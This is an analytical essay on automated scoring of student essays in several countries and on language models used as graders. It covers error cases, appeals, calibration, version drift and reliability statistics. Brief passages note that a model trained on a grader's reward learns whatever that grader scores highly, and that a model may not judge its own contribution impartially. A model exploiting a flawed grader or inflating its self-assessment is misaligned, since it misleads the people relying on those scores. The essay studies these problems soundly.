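School districts can ask the state to have a human rescore a student's written answers. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that districts made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to school leaders and the press spreading the word about automated scoring and the right to a review. Districts had rarely asked for rescoring before. The first tests scored by the engine, in December 2023, had produced a surge of zeros on writing questions, which officials attributed to causes other than the engine, including the number of students retaking the exam.

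After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The engine had given 58% of the original scores, and humans had given the other 42%. A headline that the engine was responsible for most of the mistakes would be accurate and misleading, because the engine does most of the scoring:

| First scorer | Share of all answers, 2024 | Share of raised scores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | about 72% | 58% |
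| Humans | about 28% | 42% |

If the state had been equally likely to raise a score whoever gave it, about 72% of the raised scores would have come from the engine. In proportion to the number of answers each scored, the state raised human scores nearly twice as often as the engine's. (The shares of all answers are from 2024, but humans still reviewed about a quarter of scores in 2026.)

These figures don't show that the engine is better than humans either. The system sends hard answers to human readers, and a second reading is more likely to change the score of a hard answer. Menchaca's figures also don't include how many of the 64,489 requests concerned engine scores, so nobody can calculate how often challenges to engine scores and to human scores succeeded.

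Even those success rates would depend on which answers the districts chose. Suppose 1,000 essays all deserve a 3, and an engine gives 800 of them a 3, 100 a 2 and 100 a 4. If teachers spot the 100 low scores and ask for rescoring, every request succeeds, and the engine looks very inaccurate. If they also send in 300 of the essays that correctly got a 3, only a quarter of the requests succeed, even though the engine is the same. Nobody asks for a review of the 100 essays that got a 4, so rescoring would only raise scores, and the engine would look too strict even though it gives as many high scores as low ones.

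The Texas figures fit this pattern. Corrections roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026 while requests tripled, so the share of requests that led to a correction fell from about 31% to about 21%. The engine may have improved, but it is at least as likely that districts sent in more answers whose scores were less obviously wrong.

Dallas, a large district, had higher success rates. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, human readers raised the scores on about 44% of the 4,600 tests that Dallas submitted in 2024 and nearly 40% of those submitted in 2025. (The 4,600 tests exceed the statewide total of reading requests for spring 2024, so the two counts must cover different things.) The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about one-third of scores went up. Dallas had to pay $50 for every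 test whose score did not rise and limited its requests for that reason, so it had a strong incentive to choose the tests most likely to have scoring errors.

The most worrying figure from Dallas is that 85% of the third-grade tests it sent back received a higher score. Careful selection could explain part of this, and so could automatic zeros, since third-graders received the most of them in the 2024 study. But an official who saw that figure should still want to read the essays. A changed score can also matter to the student. The News-Journal describes one who could fit an extra advanced class into her timetable.

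Texas could fairly compare the engine with its human readers on the random sample of answers that both have scored. Experts who did not know either score could rescore a few thousand of those answers, and the agency could see whose scores were closer to the experts'. This would cost little compared with scoring everything by hand, which the agency says would add $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

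### The Massachusetts error of 2025

Massachusetts introduced its engine carefully, having it rescore answers from the 2018 tests after official scoring was over. The engine rescored answers to one essay question in each of grades 3 to 8 and one short-answer question in grade 4. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) reports that the engine scored close to 400,000 answers and met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures.

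The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education gives the state's current rules in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grades 3 to 8, the engine scores every essay and a human also scores 10% of them. In grade 10, both the engine and a human score every essay. Essays that the engine can't score go to a human, and humans score all the shorter written answers.

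In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of them. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The district told the state, and the state's contractor, Cognia, found about 1,400 wrongly scored essays out of roughly 750,000, as reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Cognia had them rescored by early August, before families normally receive their full reports.

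The state's only explanation was "a technical issue". It said the error had affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten. If most districts had only one or two, a few must have had many more.

If these 1,400 essays were as likely as any others to be in the 10% human check, readers would have rescored about 140 of them. Either the fault kept the essays out of the sample, or readers gave some of them different scores and nobody recognised a pattern.

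An error affecting 140 essays would have been easy to overlook, because all the usual agreement statistics would have looked normal. If readers and the engine normally differ by at least a point on 30% of the 75,000 or so essays that both score, that makes 22,500 differences, and another 140 would increase the total by less than 1%. Even if every one of those essays had received a 0 instead of a 6, the statewide average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points.

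Crocker-Roberge suggested that having humans check 10% may not be enough. But checking 20% would only have raised the expected number of faulty essays in the sample from 140 to 280, and they still would not have shown up in the averages. Reviewing the largest disagreements individually would be a better safeguard. A human and a working engine should very rarely be six points apart on a seven-point essay, so a few dozen such cases would stand out in a daily list. Smaller errors, like the other two in Lowell, would be much harder to tell from ordinary disagreement, though investigators could find them once they knew the cause.

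The 2018 trial could not have revealed this fault because it tested how well the engine scored essays, and the problem in 2025 arose while the system was running. A testing company can look for such faults by regularly submitting a fixed set of answers with known scores, called an anchor set, and checking that the scores haven't changed. This check would reveal a fault in the whole engine, but it might miss one that affected only certain essays before they reached the engine.

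### New Jersey's new test

New Jersey had moved most of its essay scoring to machines before it introduced a new adaptive test in spring 2026. Around 2016, a human and an engine scored each essay, and another human read it if their scores were far apart. By 2025, an engine alone scored about 90% of the essays, according to a state spokesperson quoted in the wire story that Government Technology republished. For the 2026 test, Cambium proposed an arrangement like the one in Texas, in which humans would score about 25% of answers, including those the system flagged as unusual or borderline. Under the new contract, humans would therefore do more of the scoring than they had been doing.

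In July, Jorden Schiff and John Boczany of the state's education department told its board that the first year's results were late because of "extensive hand scoring" of the writing answers and because educators had to set new pass marks (*2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting*, 2026). They did not say what share of the essays humans had scored. Results for the high-school graduation test, taken in March, came out on 17 August. The department plans to release the 2027 results on 23 April. If students again finish around the start of April, that leaves about three weeks for scoring, including any human checks the state keeps.

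New Jersey's graduation test now has one extended writing task instead of two, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJGPA-A Standard Setting Summary and Cut Scores* (2026). Each essay score therefore matters more, because a correct score on a second essay can no longer offset a wrong one on the first. Students need 450 on a scale from 300 to 650, and those who fall short can retake the test, use an alternative exam or submit a portfolio.

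The state also rereads certain essays free of charge, without waiting for a complaint. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, another human scores an essay if it received the lowest possible score on both parts of the rubric and the student's total is 448 or 449, within two points of the pass mark.

This rule covers too few students. If an engine wrongly gives the lowest scores to an excellent essay, as it did in Lowell, the student may lose far more than two points. A student who deserved 460 might then get 440 and not qualify for the automatic review. The state would protect more students by rereading every essay that got the lowest scores if its author could pass with a good writing score.

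Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wanted a human to reassess the writing of every student who fails. In 2026, about 25% of students failed the language arts part of the graduation test. Rereading their essays would take about as many human readings as Cambium had already planned, but the state would still need a random sample to monitor the engine.

### What appeals and random checks can find

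A random check shows how the engine's scores compare with human scores across all the answers it covers, including those it scored too high. On the Texas third-grade question that the engine scored leniently, human readers gave an average of 0.81 points and the engine gave 0.91, which amounts to an extra point for about one pupil in ten. No parent or school would have complained about the extra points, so appeals would not have revealed the error. A random check can also compare groups fairly, whereas appeals come disproportionately from districts that know the rules and can afford the fees.

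But a random check corrects only the scores in its sample, and it can miss a serious fault that affects one essay in 500. Appeals are better at finding such faults, because a teacher who reads an essay and sees a zero can tell from that one essay that something is wrong. Appeals can also reach answers that the random check leaves out, such as the automatic zeros in Texas.

An appeal is most useful when it starts a search for similar errors. In Massachusetts, one teacher's complaint led to the correction of about 1,400 scores, most of which nobody had challenged. Texas could learn more from its 13,300 raised scores by sorting them by cause. If many had started as high-confidence engine scores, the confidence formula would need work. If many had started as automatic zeros, the agency should relax the rules that produce them. The agency could also check those rules directly by reading a random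 sample of the automatic zeros. A 1% sample from spring 2024 would have been only about 3,200 essays, and the agency could have used it to estimate how many students had wrongly lost all their points for writing.

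## When good statistics did not win consent

Texas and Massachusetts kept using their scoring engines after finding errors in the scores. Australia rejected an engine before it had scored any official essays, although the national testing authority had found it as reliable as experienced markers.

### The plan for Australia's national tests

NAPLAN is Australia's annual test of literacy and numeracy for pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Human markers scored about 900,000 essays a year, and schools complained that the results came too late to use. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA) wanted to return writing results in three weeks instead of three months once pupils took the test online.

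Its first study was *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015). Four companies received 1,014 essays on one question, each with scores from two markers, and their engines then scored another 339. NAPLAN essays get a separate score on each of ten criteria, including audience, ideas and spelling. For ideas, the two markers' scores correlated with each other at 0.79, and the engines' scores correlated with the markers' at 0.75 to 0.82.

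ACARA concluded that the engines did as well as human markers or better, and that none of the differences was statistically significant because all the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. But its own table shows two intervals for punctuation that do not overlap. The two human markers correlated at 0.77 (0.71 to 0.81), while one engine correlated with the first marker at 0.64 (0.58 to 0.70).

The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because pupils from Year 3 to Year 9 answered the same question. Across those years, average essay length rose from 118 to 371 words, and the median score rose from 19 to 33. An engine that could do little more than tell an eight-year-old's essay from a fourteen-year-old's would have agreed fairly well with the markers.

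In September 2017, federal, state and territory education ministers agreed in principle that a computer and a person would both score every essay typed in the 2018 test, according to their Education Council's *Communiqué* (2017). A senior marker would settle disagreements. RMIT ABC Fact Check's *Fact file* (2017) reported that if the computer did well, ACARA planned to make it the main marker and have humans check 10% of essays.

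### The union's expert

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union that opposed the plan, asked Les Perelman to respond to the 2015 study. His report, *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, appeared in October 2017 and called the study too flawed to justify any use of machine marking. He pointed out that ACARA had tested only one question on a convenience sample, had tested no stories, and had too few essays to check whether the engines favoured any linguistic or ethnic group. The study also falsely claimed that every engine in the Hewlett trial had agreed with human markers better than the markers agreed with each other. One of ACARA's four engines, the Lexile Writing Analyser, had been the weakest in that trial. On the first Hewlett prompt, it gave the same score as the official one 31% of the time, while the two readers gave the same score as each other 64% of the time.

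Perelman found it bizarre that Lexile did well at scoring ideas in the Australian study, since it measures text complexity and takes no account of the question. The pupils' age range is a likely explanation, because older pupils tend to have better ideas and write more complex sentences.

He was wrong to write that ACARA had never carried out the larger studies it had promised. An engine had marked about 12,000 more essays in 2016, but ACARA had not yet published the results. It also released the technical report on the first study only after RMIT ABC Fact Check asked about it. ACARA told the fact-checkers that an independent advisory group had found the 2015 study technically sound, but the group's listed members included ACARA's own research manager, Goran Lazendic.

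ACARA's best argument was that double marking carried little risk, because a person would still read every essay in 2018, and that pupils and teachers would eventually get results in time to act on them. Perelman's best argument was that if long essays with obscure words score well, teachers will teach pupils to write them. He feared the result would be "verbose, high-scoring gibberish".

A year of double marking could have settled much of the dispute. About 20% of pupils took NAPLAN online in 2018, and Year 3 pupils were to keep writing on paper, which suggests that roughly 130,000 essays would have received both a human and a machine score. A group making up 1% of those pupils would have contributed about 1,300 essays, enough to measure the standardized mean difference between its human and machine scores to within about 0.05. Researchers could also have looked at each year group separately.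 But they would have learned little about teaching in that year, because teaching might change only after schools had learned what the engine scored highly.

### The ministers' decision and the study that followed it

The ministers decided in December 2017 not to use machine marking. They issued no communiqué, and the decision became public early in 2018. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reports that New South Wales had already ruled the idea out, and that ACARA said the decision was meant to "allay" concerns. The ministers left open the possibility of reconsidering, "informed by further research", according to the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now*.

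ACARA published its larger study in January 2018, too late to affect public debate before the decision. In *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz tested one engine, CRASE, on more than 11,000 essays across 12 questions, four of which asked for stories. They judged it equivalent to very experienced markers on 11 of the 12. The exception was a story question that the markers had also found hard to score. On the first four questions, the engine's total scores typically correlated with a marker's at 0.85, compared with 0.86 between two sets of markers' scores.

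This was much better evidence than the 2015 study and answered several of Perelman's objections. It also included an attempt to trick the engine. The researchers altered 46 essays in ways meant to raise their scores without improving them:

| | Engine raised the score | Engine did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marker raised the score | 5 | 5 |
| Marker did not | 6 | 30 |

The engine and the markers were fooled about equally often, though partly by different essays. Repeating paragraphs in a good short essay raised the engine's score but not the marker's. The test was fairly lenient, because the researchers had trained the engine on some of the altered essays and counted a total score as changed only if it moved by more than four points.

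The sample was still too small to compare groups of pupils, and it left out very remote schools. The engine's ten scores for an essay were also more closely correlated with one another than a marker's were. Lazendic and colleagues note that this hardly affects the total. But it makes the separate scores less useful to teachers, who use them to find out what their pupils need to practise.

The decision apparently still stands. In March, ACARA (2026) announced that schools would get most preliminary results by the end of April but would wait until June for writing, which "takes longer to mark". Ministers may move further away from machine marking. The Education Ministers Meeting's *Communiqué* (2026) records that in July they asked officials for advice on returning the writing test to pen and paper, because of concerns about screens and children's cognitive development. A person or another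 machine would then have to transcribe each essay before an engine could score it.

Australian schools do use machine marking for lower-stakes tests. ACER, an educational research organisation, says its diagnostic writing test has scored over a million pieces of student work in the past decade.

### England's rule that a marker must be a person

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, oversees about 240 organisations that award qualifications, including the boards that run the main school exams. It wrote to all of them in September 2023 to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require human judgement in marking and that AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency.

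The first reason is that only a person can be an assessor under Ofqual's definition, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points out. Even a perfectly accurate AI engine could not be the sole marker unless Ofqual changed the rule. The rule does allow software that follows a marking scheme fixed by human experts, because Ofqual does not count it as AI.

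Ofqual restated its position in January 2026. *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as promising for training markers and checking their work but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". In slides from the same month, Ofqual (2026) says the rule covers every component of a qualification, including coursework. Joanna Williamson's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), published alongside the restatement, says that using AI as the primary marker would also break the current rules. The arrangement in Texas, where no human reads most answers, would therefore be unlawful for an English school exam. But Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for machine marking under the right conditions, and says Ofqual has not yet decided how much human involvement would be enough.

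### The 2020 grading algorithm

England had already had a revolt against a statistical model, though that model did not mark any work. The government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the pandemic. In each subject, teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students. For large classes, Ofqual's model used the rankings but not the proposed grades. It used the school's results from previous years, adjusted for the new students' earlier exam results, to calculate how many of each grade the school would receive, then assigned the grades in rank order.

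When A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of the grades in England were lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested in the streets. Four days later Ofqual let each student have the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

The model probably forecast national results better than the teachers did. After the switch to teachers' grades, almost two-fifths of A-level grades were an A or A*, compared with about a quarter in 2019. But under the model, a brilliant student at a school with a poor record could lose a university place because of how earlier students there had done. She had not sat an exam, so she could not ask anyone to reread her answers.

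The withdrawal shows that getting the overall distribution right does not make students accept an unfair individual result. It is weaker evidence that they prefer human judgement to a machine's. The switch raised many grades and lowered none, so students had good reason to welcome it whatever they thought of algorithms. A scoring engine at least bases the score on the candidate's own work, which a person can reread.

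### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

The US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) set out the writing teachers' case in a 2013 position statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. It argued that computers cannot judge logic, clarity, evidence or humour, and that computer scoring removes the purpose of writing, which is to communicate with other people. It said machines' scores agree with human readers' scores partly because testing companies train the readers to score like machines, for example by telling them to ignore factual errors. The council wanted schools to use portfolios and teams of teachers instead.

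Senior staff at ETS and Pearson had conceded the point about logic for the engines of 2010, in a passage Perelman quotes. Other supporters reply that critics idealise human marking. John Hattie, an education researcher at the University of Melbourne, told RMIT ABC Fact Check that people wrongly believe human markers score content. He also said computers were five to six times more accurate than humans, which goes far beyond anything ACARA found. Stanley Rabinowitz of ACARA conceded that an engine doesn't understand an essay, but said it can score "as if it understood".

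Hattie's reply defends engines, but it lends as much support to the NCTE's complaint about how companies train readers. Neither reply addresses the objection that a pupil who has written to persuade a reader deserves to have one. No experiment can show whether pupils have that right. Ofqual treats it as a matter of legitimate expectation, because students spend years preparing for exams that they believe trained people will mark. That is a good reason not to change the rules halfway through a course, but expectations can change if students know the rules from the start.

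The effect on teaching is partly a factual question. ACARA promised in 2015 to study whether machine marking changed what pupils wrote and how teachers taught, but the three studies it published in 2018 did not cover this. Researchers could compare essays and lessons in schools before and after a change of marker. They would need to account for pupils already learning to write for human markers' rubrics.

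Secrecy is the easiest objection to remove. CRASE scored essays using 26 features that ACARA could not disclose because they were commercially confidential. When a reporter asked Pearson to give Perelman access to its engine, a vice-president refused and explained, "He wants to show why it doesn't work." Independent testers should have access so that they can look for such failures. A government that buys an engine can make disclosure or outside testing a condition of the contract. However, disclosing a neural network's design would not explain an individual score, and Williamson warns that the methods for explaining such models can be misleading.

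Critics also fear that nobody will answer for a machine's score. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads Ofqual, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He also said appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker. A law could make the exam board responsible for every mark, whether a person or a machine gave it, and entitle each student to have a person mark the work afresh. Students would then have a remedy, but they might still get no explanation of the original mark.

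### Why New Zealand and Texas went ahead

In May 2025, New Zealand began using an engine to mark a writing test that counts towards its main school qualification. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) had first tried it on 36,000 pupils' work. NZQA's head, Grant Klinkum, told RNZ (2025) that the engine agreed with human markers 80% of the time, as often as human markers agreed with each other. That May, the engine marked over 55,000 assessments, and people marked 20,128 responses without seeing its scores. The human mark counted for these responses, most of which were near the pass mark or had been scored by the engine with low confidence.

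| | Who decided | What humans would read | Effect on the pupil | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2017 | Ministers of nine governments | Every essay at first | Low | Refused |
| England, 2023 | A regulator | All work | High | Refused as sole marker |
| Texas, 2023 | The agency that runs the test | About a quarter of answers | High for some | Adopted |
| New Zealand, 2025 | The agency that runs the test | Over a third of responses | High | Adopted |

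Neither the risk to pupils nor the availability of appeals explains these decisions. Australia rejected the most cautious plan, for the test that mattered least to individual pupils. That plan would have given every pupil a human reading without a request, while Texas offers rescoring on request.

A plan's visibility explains only a little about whether it went ahead. ACARA announced its intentions almost three years before the planned start, which gave the union time to commission an expert and win over newspapers. In Texas, many school districts apparently learned about the engine after it was in use. But Klinkum explained New Zealand's plan on national radio a month before the test, and the plan still went ahead. Opposition there continues, and the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reports a union's warnings.

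A better explanation is who makes the decision. In Texas and New Zealand, the agency that chose the scoring engine also runs the test and gains from faster or cheaper marking. Ofqual regulates exams but doesn't pay for the marking, so it would get much of the blame for a failure and little of the savings. In Australia, a proposal needed support from several governments, and the largest state's government had already rejected it. The union opposed the whole move to online testing, and the ministers may have given up machine marking to protect the rest of the plan.

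New Zealand could also point to a benefit for pupils. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, schools had asked for faster results, and results came back three and a half weeks earlier, which gave pupils who failed more time to prepare for another attempt. NZQA also commissioned an outside review, which found no substantial differences in the engine's agreement with human markers by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group, according to the response NZQA published with NZCER (2026). ACARA had no such finding to show in 2017. Attitudes to AI may also have changed, since most Australians had not used a chatbot then. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

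NZQA now plans to pilot machine marking in some end-of-year exams. Students usually have to wait a year to retake these exams, so faster marking will be less useful to those who fail.

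## How language models perform as graders

Like the testing agencies in Texas and New Zealand, an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to use a machine grader. It can start much sooner than they could, because it can make a grader in an afternoon by writing instructions for a general-purpose language model.

### Setting up an AI grader

The instructions, known as the prompt, usually contain the question, the answer to score, a rubric and the format for the verdict. Some prompts also include a correct answer for comparison or a few scored examples.

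In single-output grading, the model scores one answer or decides whether it has some property, such as toxicity. In pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical pairwise prompt, which asks the model to compare two assistants' answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, explain its view briefly, and finish with A, B or, for a tie, C. The prompt includes warnings such as "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." These warnings respond to known faults, but a model may not follow them.

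A developer can also break the rubric into a checklist of specific claims and have the model answer yes or no to each. The score is the number of yeses. The checklist takes more work to write, but the developer can then see which claims the grader gets wrong.

The harm a grading error does depends on how the grader is used. A grader that marks everything a point too low can still pick the better of two answers, because it lowers both scores equally. But its individual scores will be wrong, and if there is a pass mark, it can fail answers that should have passed.

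Researchers often change the task when they replace people with a model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores for qualities such as fluency. The human raters had a definition of fluency and compared five summaries at a time, scoring each from 1 to 5. Of three later papers on AI graders, one used its own definition and a scale of 1 to 3, one muddled the original definition with "disfluency", and one gave the model no definition. If a model's scores in one of these papers differ from the human scores, the cause could be the model or the instructions.

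### Where the verdicts count

AI grading spread quickly after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, judge chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. The Hewlett trial had provided the same kind of evidence for essay engines, and in both cases a grader that agrees with people can also share their bad habits.

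Developers have since given AI graders more tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues describe models that score benchmarks, label data and supply the reward in training. Errors in benchmark scores mislead the people who read them. In training, the model learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, so errors in the reward can change how the model behaves.

Companies also use AI graders to support public claims. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks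 and how much AI they used. A separate Claude grader then rated the automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which people only supervise.

The 26% estimate depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between "leads" and the level below it, "collaborates". More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher and none was fully autonomous, so about 65% was at "collaborates". If the grader had wrongly moved one in ten collaborative tasks up a level, the true figure for "leads" would be about 19%. The reported rise from under 1% in February is harder to explain by leniency alone if the same grader applied the same standard to both months. An outsider would need to know how often the grader confuses the two levels to judge the estimate. A model also may not be an impartial judge of its own contribution.

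### Twelve models score the same essays

The most thorough study of how severely AI models grade, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), uses methods that testing researchers developed for human readers. It had twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from the four prompts in the Hewlett data that asked for real essays. One model became unavailable before it could score the English essays.

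On the Portuguese essays, eleven of the twelve models gave lower scores on average than the human markers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores, while the one exception, Meta's Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly a model grades, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation alone would have picked Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 147 points below the human scores. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a slightly lower correlation, 0.50, but averaged only 23 points below.

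Trained human readers differ much less in severity than the models do. On the English essays, the two readers' averages differed by at most about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders tend to have a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the readers'.

All twelve models had a QWK between 0.18 and 0.38 on the Portuguese essays, far below the 0.70 that testing companies usually require. This may be partly due to the human scores, which came from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them. Two trained readers scored all the English essays. Across the four prompts, the best model's correlation with the first reader ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, and the second reader's correlation with the first ranged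 from 0.62 to 0.77. On one prompt, where the essays were long narratives, the best model's correlation was higher than the second reader's.

### When the model changes version

Five pairs of models in the study were older and newer versions from the same company. The table shows how the Portuguese scores would have changed if a developer had switched from the older version to the newer one.

| Change of version | Change in average score | QWK before | QWK after |
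|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would produce. Some newer versions were harsher and others more lenient, and they were not always closer to the human scores. If a school had used Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, its pupils would have appeared to get much worse at writing. The same could happen to a company that tracks its AI system's quality with a grader that someone else updates.

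Agreement, measured by QWK, also changed measurably in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change but agreement would not, which would have made the change hard to notice. Changes in average scores are easier to detect than changes in agreement. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five changes, and about 100 essays would have revealed the smallest. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so some of the changes could have come from the software around a model rather than the model itself.

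### What calibration repaired

This study calibrated each model by having it score some essays that already had human scores, then using the difference to correct its other scores. Without calibration, the models' typical error (root mean squared error) on the Portuguese essays was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average error on 10 of these anchor essays reduced this to 167 points. Using more anchor essays helped only slightly further, reducing the error to 162 points with 30 and 160 with 100.

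Much of the error remained because severity was only part of it. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance around that average. Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and an average error of 189, so perfect correction for severity would leave a typical error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153. Nova 2 Lite had a typical error of 165 and an average error of 23, so the same correction would leave about 163. Sonnet 4.6, the most severe grader, would then be slightly more accurate than Nova 2 Lite. Severity would be a poor reason for a developer to reject Sonnet 4.6, because it is the easiest fault to fix.

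The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human scores but failing scores from the older Nova Lite. Calibration on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but with the corrected scores another 16% of all essays passed despite failing human scores. About a quarter of the pass-fail results still disagreed with the human scores, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make such decisions alone.

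A single correction also fails if a grader's severity depends on the quality of the essay. On two of the four English prompts, all eleven models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to the human readers. On the long narratives, the pattern mostly reversed. When Sunkavalli rephrased the English rubric, the models' order of severity also changed considerably, though rephrasing the Portuguese one barely changed it. A correction from one task or prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

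Having the same model score an essay several times does little for accuracy. Only about a fifth of the variation in scores that did not come from the essays or the topics was difference between one model's repeated scores for the same essay. Averaging many repeats can remove that fifth, but not the rest, which comes from differences between models. Most of the models were quite consistent, but Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found scores that varied so much between runs that the worst were almost arbitrary. Consistency depends on the task, the model and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into the model's choice of words. At temperature zero, one of Sunkavalli's models gave identical scores every time.

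Models can also show a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay affects the separate scores for grammar, argument and other qualities. In a test with six of the cheaper models, having the model score each quality in a separate request roughly halved this effect. It is unclear whether the effect is stronger in models than in people, because Sunkavalli's two comparisons gave opposite results.

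Students wrote all the essays in the study, so the sizes of these errors may well be different for chatbot answers or computer code. The models were also older than the leading ones at the end of 2026, and they had to give a score without writing out their reasoning first. The need to measure severity for each grader and version probably still applies. Sunkavalli's whole study cost about $460 in model fees, so expense is not a good reason to skip this measurement.

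### Why an error-free grader got a reliability of 0.52

Developers who have no trusted scores, known as gold labels, to test a grader against may instead calculate a reliability coefficient from the grader's own verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this coefficient can depend almost entirely on the answers rather than on the grader.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu either left out the other claims entirely or replaced them with sentences on similar points that did not satisfy the checklist. Because Zhu had built the answers, the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged, yes or no, whether each answer contained each claim, and returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

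The coefficient, called KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones:

KR-20 = (K ÷ (K − 1)) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of total scores)

K is the number of items, here 10, and p is the share of answers that satisfy an item. In the correct verdicts, p was about 0.55 for each item, so the sum of p(1 − p) across items is about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.48. The total scores had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.48/4.67), or 0.52.

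These verdicts contain no errors, so the low KR-20 does not indicate a fault in the scorer. It is low because the claims in each answer were selected at random, and an answer that contained one claim was only slightly more likely to contain another. If some answers had contained nearly all the claims and others almost none, the totals would have varied more and KR-20 would have been higher. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 for a grader with Haiku's error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

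Haiku's verdicts gave a coefficient of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. This close match was partly luck. If Haiku had made the same number of errors at random, its coefficient would have averaged 0.47, but its errors tended to occur in the same answers, which raised the coefficient again. A developer could wrongly conclude from the 0.52 alone that Haiku was a poor grader, or from its closeness to 0.5231 that Haiku was perfect.

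Measured against the correct verdicts, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from answers (false accepts) and rejected 0.1% of the claims that were present (false rejects). These rates imply that 84 of its 85 errors were false accepts. For example, it gave an answer about refrigerators credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the errors, so rewriting a few items might remove many of them.

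The overall error rate of 4.7% does not show this imbalance, which matters because the two kinds of error have different consequences. A false reject might waste a developer's time on an answer that was fine. If the checklist covers safety requirements, a false accept could let through an answer that fails one of them.

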